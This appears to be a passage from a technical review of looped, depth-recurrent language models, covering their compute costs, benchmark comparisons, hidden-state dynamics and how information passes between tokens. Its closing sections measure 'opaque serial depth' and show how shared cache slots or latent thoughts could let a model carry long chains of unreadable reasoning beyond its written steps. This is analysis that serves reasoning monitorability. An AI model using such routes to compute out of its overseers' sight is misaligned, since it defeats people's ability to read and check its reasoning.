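Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the cost of sharing weights by training 116 small models on educational web pages. Every model ran 20 layers per token. The looped ones had a prelude and a coda of two layers each. To the usual formula for predicting loss from model size and data, they added a count of "effective" parameters,

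N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, four loops would be as good as four separate copies of the block. If it were 0, the extra loops would be wasted. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

The table's third column applies the formula to whole layers and ignores the small adapter. The last column compares each looped design with the unlooped one at equal training compute, using the best model size for each. A loss gap of 0.06 means about 6 per cent higher perplexity.

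| Loops | Layers stored | Worth, in separate layers | Extra loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 15.0 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 9.2 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training an unlooped model with a billion. When Schwethelm and colleagues trained another pair of models with about 20 times as much computation, the four-loop model was still behind the unlooped one by 0.061. The gap does not seem to go away with scale, at least over this range.

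The exponent depends on the training recipe. Truncated backpropagation, which Huginn's developers used, lowered φ to 0.38, meaning each loop helped less, presumably because the early loops get so little training signal. The loss still fell, because each step took less compute and left room for more training tokens, so a lower loss alone doesn't show that looping has improved. Replacing the simple input injection with "hyperconnections", which carry two parallel copies of the state from loop to loop and mix them, raised φ to 0.65. With that change, two loops matched or beat the unlooped model at some budgets. However, the unlooped model didn't get hyperconnections, and might have improved with them too.

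Because loss on web text doesn't test reasoning, Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted the exponent to particular kinds of task. Sharing weights hurt performance less on knowledge questions and reading comprehension than on text in general, though separate layers still did better. On maths problems and reasoning primitives, they found no consistent difference between looped and unlooped models, which fits poorly with the claim that looping favours reasoning. Scale may explain the discrepancy. By a rough estimate, the billion-parameter model of Saunshi and colleagues took about 70 times as much computation as the largest models in the main set of runs, and about four times as much as the larger pair. The advantage Saunshi and colleagues found may also have depended on looping the whole stack, since the models in this study looped only the middle.

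### Two loops in a 20-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues claim that a looped model can outperform even a larger model with the same training budget. Their mixture-of-experts model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion per token. They compared it with their own reproduction of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion per token. Both trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead for the rest of training. Four smaller pairs of models gave the same result.

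Gao and colleagues gave Loopie and the unlooped model the same training time, but not the same amount of arithmetic. Loopie stores 27 layers and runs each twice, while the unlooped model stores 48. A model with fewer stored layers needs less memory for intermediate results during training, so each chip could process twice as many texts at once, which made better use of the hardware. Gao and colleagues used the time this saved to make Loopie wider, and they estimate that it does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers as the unlooped model. They acknowledge this difference, but their phrase "the same compute budget" could easily mislead. A developer who rents chips by the hour may care only about training time, but anyone who uses the finished model must run the extra arithmetic for every token.

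*A Pipeline-Parallel System for Depth-Recurrent Models* (Xi, Qin and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) gives some support to the idea that looping saves memory that can be used to increase speed. The team trained looped models of 8 to 60 billion parameters about as fast as unlooped models of equal depth, with up to a third less peak memory. They did not measure accuracy.

Loopie's lead is an average over eight tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. None is a set of mathematics problems to work through. Looping should help least on this kind of test, so the lead may come from Loopie's extra width or from the order of its loops. Loopie runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on. A smaller version did better with this order than with repeats of the whole stack once training had passed about 1.2 trillion tokens. In this order, the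 output of the top layers never returns to the bottom layers, so any gain from looping can't come from processing a finished result again.

Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of each further loop fell quickly compared with adding layers. The teams behind Loopie and Nanbeige4.2-3B thus arrived at the same number. The more recent *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a recipe meant to make further loops more worthwhile in mixture-of-experts models of about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It gives each loop its own router.

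### When training text is scarce

More separate layers can also be a handicap. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 million words, repeated ten times, and tested their grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A model with twelve layers run four times scored 76.2 per cent, while one with 48 separate layers and the same computation per token scored 70.8. The researchers registered this comparison in advance and trained each model three times, so the 5.4-point difference is fairly reliable.

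The same 12 layers run once scored 75.2. The looped model scored about one point higher with four times the computation, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the looped model also had input injection, which the ordinary one lacked. The 48-layer model had the lowest training loss and the worst grammar, a sign that it had overfitted the training text. Looping avoided that by not adding weights. But a developer with this little text could avoid it with less computation by running 12 layers once, an option that the comparison at equal computation leaves out.

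### Looping a finished model

The easiest experiment is to repeat some of the layers in an already trained model. As the previous section explained, Chen and colleagues do this in small steps that approximate the output of a single run. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, repeating four of the 28 layers raised the average score over 16 tests by 0.55 points. Repeating six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeating all 28 lowered it by nearly 28 points, to half its original value. The best blocks of layers to repeat are in the middle of the model, where layers are most alike.

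In the Qwen3 family, larger models gained more over the range that Chen and colleagues tested, although one might expect them to gain less because they already have more layers. Repeating four layers raised the average score by 0.22 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.55 at 1.7 billion and 0.85 at 4 billion. They also report a gain of 1.14 points for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but that result comes from a single test of common sense, so it can't show that the trend in averages continues.

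The largest gains came on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests. A 4-billion-parameter model, for example, gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This suggests that the repeats make the model's usual computation slightly more accurate, as the method is designed to do. Extra steps of reasoning would probably have helped most with mathematics. The gains are too small to show much about what a model trained with loops could do.

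### Loops against written steps

Huginn's GSM8K score rises from 0 to 42 per cent with more loops, but the model also uses chain of thought in this test. The prompt contains eight worked solutions, and the model writes out its own steps before it answers. The rise therefore shows that written reasoning improves when the model runs more loops per token. The test doesn't measure how well 32 loops would do without the writing, so it doesn't establish whether loops or chain of thought gives more correct answers for the same computation.

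A fair comparison would allow the model that reasons in writing many more tokens. At 32 loops, Huginn has an effective depth of 132 and uses as much computation on one token as an ordinary eight-layer model uses on about 16, so its 200-token solution would be compared with one of roughly 3,300 tokens. The unlooped model would also have to be trained to write such long solutions, since Huginn restricted to one loop can't solve the problems at any length. Xu and Sato's comparison of loops with written steps did not hold total computation equal either.

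The evidence for loops is therefore strongest on tasks where a model must repeat an operation or combine facts it already holds, but even there, the evidence at equal computation comes mainly from small models and artificial tasks. Separate layers are a better use of computation for predicting ordinary text under most of the recipes tested so far. Developers can't tell from the published scores how many extra loops would match a given amount of written reasoning.

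## What happens in the hidden state during the loops

Test scores show that extra loops can help, but not what the loops do. The loops might refine one answer, making a rough prediction more accurate each time. They might work in steps, with a later loop using an intermediate result from an earlier one. Or they might explore alternatives, favouring one candidate before switching to another. A model could also combine these, or do different things at different tokens. Much of the evidence comes from Huginn, whose weights are public.

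### Decoding, tracking and intervening

Many studies decode the hidden state, or convert it into something readable, before the computation has finished. The quickest method, called the logit lens, applies only the model's last step to an intermediate state, which gives token probabilities. In Huginn, researchers can also send the state through the coda first, which gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped at that loop. A third method is to train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to extract a particular piece of information from the state. Decoding can show that the state contains information, but not that later loops use it. The first two methods can also miss an intermediate result that the state encodes in a form unlike any token.

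To track the hidden state, researchers record the vector after each loop and calculate how far it has moved, in what direction, and whether it stops moving. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token, so plots of its path show only the few directions in which the states vary most. Steps that get smaller show that the state is settling, but these measurements don't show what the state means.

Intervening means changing something and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, for example, a researcher runs the model on two questions, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the second answer shifts towards the first. This can show that a state causes what follows, which the other two methods can't. However, a patched state may be one that the model would never produce by itself, in which case its effect is weak evidence about how the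 model normally works. The studies below use coarser interventions, such as changing the question, the starting noise or the way the model is trained. None of them patches a candidate answer or an intermediate result into a later loop.

### A model that changes its answer

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a looped model considers alternatives. Cui and Ye put together 260 four-choice questions covering factual recall, definitions, logic, arithmetic and deliberately misleading wording. They ran Huginn for 30 loops on each question, decoded the state through the coda after every loop, and recorded the probability of each option.

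Every question came in three versions. In the base version, all the wrong options were plausible and related to the question. In the easy version, the wrong options were obviously unrelated to it. In the third version, another wrong option replaced the correct one. Huginn ran on each version 25 times, for a total of 19,500 runs. The options were in random order because their position in the list often affects which one a language model picks.

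In one question, the model was told that starfish aren't fish, despite the name, and had to choose what they are classified as. In the early loops, it gave the four options roughly equal probability. Then "fish" became the most likely, and some loops later "echinoderm", the correct answer, overtook it and stayed ahead. Cui and Ye call these phases exploration, shallow commitment and backtracking. In other runs, the first option to become the most likely stayed that way.

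They counted a run as backtracking if one option was the most probable for at least three loops in a row, a different option was later the most probable for at least three in a row, and the second of these was the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of instances of the base version. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72 per cent of reversals, the second closest in 22 per cent and the least close in 6 per cent. (The researchers measured closeness by turning the question and the options into vectors and comparing their directions.)

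These three figures add up to 100 per cent, so none of the reversals they count abandoned the correct answer. Either Huginn never made that mistake, which would be surprising, or the breakdown leaves such cases out. Cui and Ye compare the 72 per cent with a chance level of 25 per cent, but chance is 33 per cent because there are only three wrong options to choose from. The result is still more than twice that, so the early favourite is not a random pick.

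It is less clear that changing its answer helps the model. Instances with a reversal had 34 per cent higher accuracy than the others, and Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate "specifically because it revises". But only 52 per cent of reversals ended on the correct answer. If the 34 per cent is a relative increase, the instances without a reversal were right about 39 per cent of the time. If it means percentage points, they were right 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The two groups probably also contained different questions. Huginn may stay with its first choice when it lacks the relevant fact, and these failures would lower the accuracy of the group without reversals. A better test would compare the answers before and after each reversal, and include changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

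The different versions of the questions provide an intervention on the input, though not on the hidden state. Cui and Ye treated exploration as over once the decoded probabilities had changed by less than 0.01 in Kullback–Leibler divergence for three loops in a row. With only two options, a shift from 50 to 57 per cent would give about that value. Exploration lasted 54 per cent longer with plausible wrong options than with unrelated ones. The paper's abstract instead describes the unrelated options as shortening exploration by 54 per cent, which is a different quantity. If exploration took 15.4 loops with plausible options and 10 with unrelated ones, the reduction would be 35 per cent.

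When no option was correct, the entropy of the predictions stayed high for all 30 loops. Cui and Ye infer that the model carries out a search that ends only when it finds something. But high entropy doesn't mean that the probabilities are still changing. The entropy would also stay high if they had settled at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

### How settling can look like search

A reversal shows that early and late loops favour different answers, but not that the model compared the two. Suppose two options have scores that start at 0 and don't affect each other. At every loop, option A's score moves four fifths of the remaining distance to its final value of 1, while option B's score moves one fifth of the remaining distance to its final value of 2.

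| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score of B | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.48 |

A leads for the first three loops and B leads after that. This counts as backtracking under the definition above, although no step evaluates or rejects A. The toy model can also imitate the effect of changing the options. If A is less plausible, with a final score of only 0.3, B leads from the first loop. If no option has a high final score, none gains a clear lead.

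Cui and Ye describe two speeds, a fast match on surface similarity and then slower "verification and correction". The toy model has the two speeds but no verification. Their data fit both verification and settling, although a settling account still needs a reason why the better answer takes longer to rise. The better answer probably needs more steps of computation, such as processing the "aren't" in the starfish question, and that would be a benefit of looping even if no search takes place. Patching could help to distinguish the two accounts. If a researcher suppressed "fish" in the state at the loop where it is the top answer, and "echinoderm" then rose on exactly the same schedule, its rise would not depend on any comparison with "fish".

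The even probabilities in the first loops are also weak evidence of exploration, because Huginn starts from random numbers and would produce the same pattern if it had barely processed the question. Averaging over different orders of the options could also produce it. If the model at first gave 97 per cent to whichever option was listed first and 1 per cent to each of the others, the average over many random orders would be about 25 per cent for every option.

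Predictions decoded from the early loops should also be read with caution because the coda was rarely trained on so few loops. Cui and Ye call the decoded predictions an exact readout because the coda encountered every loop count during training. But under Huginn's training distribution, only about one training step in 400 stopped after five loops or fewer. The early predictions are still what the model would output if it stopped at that point.

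### No sign of ordered steps

Seven months earlier, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had looked for a different pattern in the same model. They asked whether Huginn works out a calculation in the order a person would write it down. For 2 × 3 + 1, a person first gets 6 and then 7. If the loops follow that order, 6 should become a likely token in an early loop and 7 in a later one.

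Lu and colleagues instructed Huginn to give only the final answer and ran it for 16 loops. It got 19 per cent of 2,000 such sums right. From these, they kept the 67 whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, since numbers of several tokens would be harder to follow. They then ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by probability after each loop.

Both results rose quickly in the ranking during the first loops, without the expected delay between them, and the final result was generally ahead of the intermediate one. Around the sixth loop, the order reversed in most of the examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model could be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they leave the question open. Such a reversal would also be consistent with the settling account above.

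The team's results also depended on how they decoded the state. After the fourth and last layer of the core, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda gave words like "answer". This may be because the fourth layer has to prepare its output for both the coda and the next loop. Lu and colleagues therefore used the logit lens after the third layer and the coda after the fourth. Cui and Ye also used the coda after complete loops, so this problem doesn't undermine their decoding.

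The search for ordered steps covered only sums with two operations. A loop has four layers, so both operations may fit into one or two loops, and the intermediate result might be present too briefly to show up in an average. The loops could also use a method that has no such order, as in the pointer example, where the model repeatedly doubles the distance it covers. Lu and colleagues accept that latent reasoning may be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect, and recommend activation patching as the next step.

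They also tested Huginn on the GSM8K problems without written steps. Accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written steps and 64 loops, it was 38 per cent under the more lenient marking scheme. On these problems, Huginn's loops make up for very little of the accuracy lost when the written steps are removed.

These results are compatible with those of Cui and Ye. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so the model only has to score them, whereas in the sums it has to produce the intermediate result itself. Huginn may be able to shift between given answers without being able to carry out a series of steps.

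### Where the state goes

Studies that track the hidden state across loops find that it usually settles. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each state was from its final state. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model like those McLeish and colleagues built all approached a fixed point quickly. Ouro's steps became small, but its state kept drifting and never reached a fixed point.

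At a fixed point, the layers still change the state, but their changes cancel out over each loop. For example, if a block's first layer adds 3 to the state and its second layer halves the result, the fixed point is 3, because 3 + 3 = 6 and half of 6 is 3. The state is 6 between the two layers, so it alternates between 3 and 6 as the loops continue. Blayney and colleagues found cycles like this in real models, where the state after each layer settles at its own fixed point. They also proved that a layer's attention pattern changes from one loop to the next by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, so attention must settle along with the state. Once a model is in such a cycle, every loop repeats the same operations on the same states, so more loops can't add steps of reasoning.

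The hidden state may take a curved path before it settles. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 in which three groups of middle layers each looped separately. Within each group, the steps shrank quickly, typically within 5 to 10 loops. Late in training, successive steps pointed about 50 to 60 degrees apart, so the path curved. Moves from one group to the next were much larger than the steps within a group. Pappone and colleagues take this to mean that loops make fine adjustments while moving to different layers makes coarse changes, though they describe their evidence as observational. Small steps may still matter, since one could be enough to change which answer is the most probable.

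Huginn's hidden state also follows some more unusual paths. Geiping and colleagues saw it circle in an orbit at some tokens, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. At others it drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a "slider". They suggest that the model could use a slider to count its loops. This would be useful because the core has no other record of how many loops have run. The same orbits and sliders appeared when the loop started from different random numbers, so they don't depend on one particular random start.

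Orbits are rare, though. Blayney and colleagues checked every token in the GSM8K test questions and found that only about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's states failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 per cent when they added the long opening instruction used in the original plots of orbits, which tells the model to be a careful and thoughtful assistant. Blank tokens of the same length gave 0.05 per cent, so length alone doesn't account for the increase. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye, and a state that circled within a small enough region would have counted as settled. Even so, a counter that appears at so few tokens can't be how Huginn usually organises its computation.

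The time a state takes to settle varies from token to token. When Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn an unsafe question, the state settled especially slowly at the key words of the question and at the start of the reply, and they write that the model "deliberated" more there. But slow settling shows only that the state kept changing for longer. In another test, Huginn's predictions took about 3.5 more loops to settle for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. If each loop were a step of reasoning, one might expect mathematics to take longer.

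In the second part of their study of looped models, Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2 per cent per loop. In Huginn, later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text correlated only weakly (0.14) with how long it took to settle. A later token can settle before an earlier one only if it depends little on the parts of the earlier token's state that are still changing. The loops therefore don't finish tokens one at a time from left to right.

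If only the final state matters, a model could perhaps skip the loops that lead to it. Huang and colleagues tested this with their own models, which normally run five loops. They trained a small network to predict, without looping, the state that the full model would reach on a prompt. The full model ran one loop from the predicted state and then wrote its answer with the usual five loops per token. In the largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, the average score on seven tests fell from 60.0 to 55.5 per cent, and accuracy on GSM8K from 47.9 to 32.9 per cent. Processing the prompt with only two ordinary loops gave 33.1 per cent on GSM8K, so on mathematics the shortcut did no better than stopping early. The later loops evidently computed something that the small network had not learned to compute in fewer steps, even though their result was close to a fixed point.

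### The work inside one loop

In an ordinary transformer, different layers tend to do different jobs. Early layers often mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the most useful summary of the text, and late layers turn it into a prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that a looped model usually repeats all of these jobs within each loop, instead of gathering information in the first loop and preparing the output in the last.

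Blayney and colleagues scored each layer by how widely its attention was spread, from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread over all the tokens it can see. They then compared the pattern of scores in each loop, together with any prelude and coda, with the pattern in an ordinary model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in exactly the same way. The converted Llama model reached 0.89 on average, Parcae 0.81 and Ouro 0.47. Huginn, at −0.24, didn't resemble the ordinary model at all. They attribute this to Huginn's normalisation, which prevents the very large values that seem to produce the usual pattern. The converted model's high correlation is unsurprising because its layers came from an ordinary Llama. Parcae's is more interesting because it learned the pattern while training from scratch.

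The larger Ouro model goes through the pattern twice per loop. Its developers made it by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers partway through training, and each half of its stack still resembles a complete Llama model. With four loops, the state goes through the whole pattern eight times.

Ouro has no coda, so the last layers of its stack have to prepare the output at the end of every loop. When Blayney and colleagues decoded its hidden state layer by layer on multiple-choice science questions, accuracy in the later loops started high, fell in the early layers and rose again towards the end. Each loop appears to write a draft prediction into the state, which the next loop then seems to convert back into a form that the middle layers can work on. Ouro's training objective encourages this because it includes the prediction loss after each of the four loops.

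The larger Ouro model's answers change from loop to loop. Its MMLU score rises with each loop up to the fourth, by amounts that imply at least 16 per cent of its answers changed at the second loop, 6 per cent at the third and 1 per cent at the fourth. The true figures are probably higher, since changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right. We can't tell from these scores whether the model dropped an answer to which it had given a high probability or had no clear favourite until a later loop.

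If loops gradually refined a prediction, the model would normally become more certain as it looped. In Huginn, a linear probe's accuracy on the science questions improved for about ten loops and then levelled off, which is consistent with refinement. But when Blayney and colleagues measured the entropy of the decoded predictions in several looped models, it did not fall meaningfully between loops. Cui and Ye saw entropy fall in Huginn, but only for the answers to multiple-choice questions. Refinement may be easiest to see when a question has a few clear answers to choose from.

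Blayney and colleagues also tested whether the loops keep doing the same work because the state settles. They trained small Parcae-style models that differed only in the share of the old state that carries over to the next loop. They trained all the models with up to 16 loops and then ran them for up to 128. With a share of 0.25, the state stayed stable, predictions stayed about as good, and each layer kept the attention pattern it had learned. With a share of 1, the state kept growing, predictions got worse beyond the trained range, and the attention patterns drifted. This is stronger evidence of a link between stability and consistent behaviour than a comparison of finished models can provide. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stability helps or restricts reasoning.

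### Puzzle solvers that guess

Small recurrent networks built for puzzles make it easier to see what the loops achieve, because every puzzle has one correct solution. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced one such network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has a high-level and a low-level module. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that the low-level module updates its state at every step, using its own previous state, the puzzle and the high-level module's state, which stays fixed for several low-level steps. The design suggests that the high-level module forms a slowly changing plan that guides the low-level module's faster computation.

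HRM's two-module structure is not the main reason for its performance, according to Ren and Liu (2026) in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*. They cite two sets of ablation studies, in which researchers removed or replaced parts of the model. One set comes from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's work on the Tiny Recursive Model, a later variant of HRM. Ren and Liu therefore treat the two modules as one block that repeats.

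After training on altered copies of 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, HRM solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles, but it sometimes failed on a grid with a single empty cell. On nearly complete grids, it kept a correct solution only about 75 per cent of the time. In the other cases, further loops made the solution wrong. HRM's training method relies on the assumption that a correct solution is a fixed point, which further loops leave unchanged, but the training data contained no easy puzzles from which HRM could have learned this. When Ren and Liu added partly solved puzzles to the training data, the failures on easy grids disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose to 59.9 per cent.

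On a single hard puzzle, HRM's error typically drops a little, stays level for many loops, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. These sudden drops happen at different loops on different puzzles, so the average error falls smoothly and looks like steady refinement. Any average over questions or runs, including those for Huginn, could hide similar jumps.

In some failures, the state settles at a false fixed point, a grid that breaks the rules of Sudoku but has fewer conflicts than similar grids, and further loops don't change it. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses a state and keeps it whether or not it is correct. They then increased the number of guesses by using altered versions of each puzzle and several versions of the model. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent.

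"Guessing" may be too strong a word, since HRM finds solutions far more often than blind chance would, and a system that makes good guesses and rejects bad ones would be searching. The false fixed points show that HRM often fails to reject bad guesses. It is also a specialised network that fills in a whole grid at once, so its failures may not carry over to language models. Still, HRM can leave a wrong answer after many loops or stay with one indefinitely, so a jump to the right answer is poor evidence that the model recognised its earlier mistake.

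## What passes from one token to the next

When reasoning needs more steps than one token's loops can supply, the model has to pass its results to the next token. It can write them as tokens, leave them in the KV cache, or feed a hidden state forward as an input.

A written token carries the least information. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so one token can convey at most 16 bits. Its hidden state has 5,280 numbers at each position and, at 16 bits per number, could hold as much information as 5,280 tokens, although it is unclear how much of that capacity the model uses. But a token enters at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it, and it stays in the text, where the model and its users can read it again. Each token also adds a position, so the record grows with the reasoning.

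The KV cache also grows, and it holds far more than the text. But in an ordinary transformer, it can't carry a result from a deep layer to a shallow one. A hidden state fed forward as an input does reach layer 1 in full, but people can't read it as they read text.

### What writing a result down does to it

Writing makes a result discrete, because the model has to pick one entry from a fixed list. Suppose it gives "7" a probability of 0.55 and "9" a probability of 0.45. Once it has written 7, the next pass receives the same input as if 7's probability had been 0.99. That input doesn't show that 9 was a close second, though some of this information may survive in what the upper layers stored in the KV cache before the choice.

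Picking an entry also removes small errors. If a running total is carried as a continuous value and gains an error of 0.02 at every step, it is off by 0.6 after 30 steps, and the nearest whole number is wrong. A model that writes down the nearest whole number at each step discards the error each time and ends with the exact total. However, a single error of 0.6 would be rounded to an error of a full unit, and the written figure would look as certain as a correct one. Saunshi and colleagues use the same kind of rounding in their proof that loops can imitate a written chain of thought.

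Writing down a result commits the model to one option, at least until it writes something else. Some designs avoid this by feeding in an average of many token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. That keeps several options open, but the later layers may not have learned to use an average of the vectors for "left" and "right".

How much a model loses by rounding depends on what it has learned to put in the vectors. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text in parallel and revises it over several steps, passing on vectors as well as tokens. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that the model still performs well when it keeps only the most likely item in the distribution it passes on. The rest of the distribution seems to matter little in this model for most tasks, but a model that relied on it more could lose more by rounding.

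### Opaque serial depth

A model that can take many steps without writing can do more reasoning that nobody can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this capacity by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between points that people can interpret. For an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the chain covers one forward pass.

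Counting layers would be too crude, since it isn't obvious what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers each. Adding four numbers then takes two steps, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
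- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 9. Strictly, it is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. (Without a limit on size, a giant lookup table could replace any network.) Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound, so researchers report these bounds.

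| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate steps are readable | 23,571 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the Gemma 3 figures by hand for the longest text each model accepts. Their automatic calculator gives results about 28 per cent higher. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth. The last two figures come from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If DiffusionGemma's intermediate steps are not readable, its depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, although it normally stops after 12 to 16 steps. What counts as readable can therefore affect the depth far more than the details of the network do.

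Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for making that decision before training starts. A model's intermediate output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have neither added new symbols or vectors to it nor trained the model to use it as a code for something else. The output still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the chain of thought illegible. The measure thus tracks how much a model could compute without producing output that counts as readable, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the model's written reasoning is informative.

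Running a whole stack k times per token multiplies the depth by k, whether or not the copies share weights. A stack of 60 layers run twice is as deep as one of 120 separate layers. For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. With Huginn's width of 5,280 and a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer contributes 81 steps. One loop gives 8 layers and a depth of about 650, while 32 loops give 132 layers and a depth of about 10,700, ignoring the small adapter. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000, so even 32 loops leave Huginn within the range of ordinary models. (The two teams count operations differently, so this figure shouldn't be compared with the table.)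 Huginn's state also changes little in many of its later loops, which add to the depth without necessarily adding to the reasoning.

### Separate and shared caches

This calculation for Huginn holds only if each loop has its own cache. Loop 1 of a new token then reads what loop 1 stored at earlier tokens, loop 2 reads what loop 2 stored, and so on. Information can move to a later token or a later loop, but not to an earlier loop. So a chain of computation can't run through more loops than one token gets, however long the text is, unless it passes through a written token.

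Keeping a separate cache for each loop takes a lot of memory. At 32 loops, Huginn's four core layers store 128 sets of keys and values for every token. Geiping and colleagues therefore tried giving each token a fixed number of slots, k. Loop i reads and writes slot i mod k.

With 10 loops and 5 slots, loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, and loop 6 goes back to slot 1 and overwrites it. By the time the token is finished, the slots hold the entries from loops 6 to 10. The next token reads slot 1 at its own loop 1, where it finds the entry from the previous token's loop 6. That entry already depends on five completed loops. When the new token reaches its own loop 6, it can store something that depends on ten, which the token after that can read at loop 1. The longest chain that avoids the written text grows as follows:

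| Tokens generated | Separate caches | Five shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 loops | 10 loops |
| 2 | 10 loops | 15 loops |
| 3 | 10 loops | 20 loops |
| 100 | 10 loops | 505 loops |

With n tokens, the model can run 10 + 5(n − 1) loops. It must still write tokens to get the extra loops, but they could be filler, because the cache carries the results. With 32 loops and 4 slots, loop 1 reads an entry that depends on 28 loops. By the formula above, Huginn's opaque serial depth would then reach about 900,000 after 100 tokens, compared with 10,700 if the caches were separate. Sheffield and colleagues also conclude that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens when loops share a cache in this way.

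This path is possible, but that doesn't show that any model uses it. Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn with 4 shared slots on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and it scored 5.86, compared with 5.63 with the standard cache. Sharing didn't lower the score, but the test doesn't show whether results passed from late loops to early ones. Huginn wasn't trained to pass results this way. When a looped transformer processes a training text in parallel, all positions go through loop 1 together, so loop 1 never attends to an entry from loop 6. The same is true when it reads a prompt in parallel, so the chain can lengthen only once the model generates tokens one by one. Sharing works without training because the same weights produce the keys and values in every loop, which gives the entries a common format. A model trained with shared slots, one token after another, might learn to use the path.

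Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's first loop from the previous token's final hidden state instead of from random numbers. Predictions settled one or two loops sooner on average. But Huginn is supposed to reach the same final state wherever the loop starts, and to the extent that it does, any result carried in the starting state will be lost. The method may therefore save loops without giving the model a usable memory.

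### Hidden states in place of written steps

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, is designed to carry results this way. After reading a question, it uses the last hidden state as the input at the next position, in place of a written token's vector. It repeats this for a number of "latent thoughts" and then writes its answer. Training replaces the written steps with latent thoughts in stages and corrects the model only on its answer. Each thought goes through the whole stack and occupies its own position, so later thoughts can attend to it. According to Sheffield and colleagues, a thousand thoughts would give a thousand times the opaque serial depth of one forward pass.

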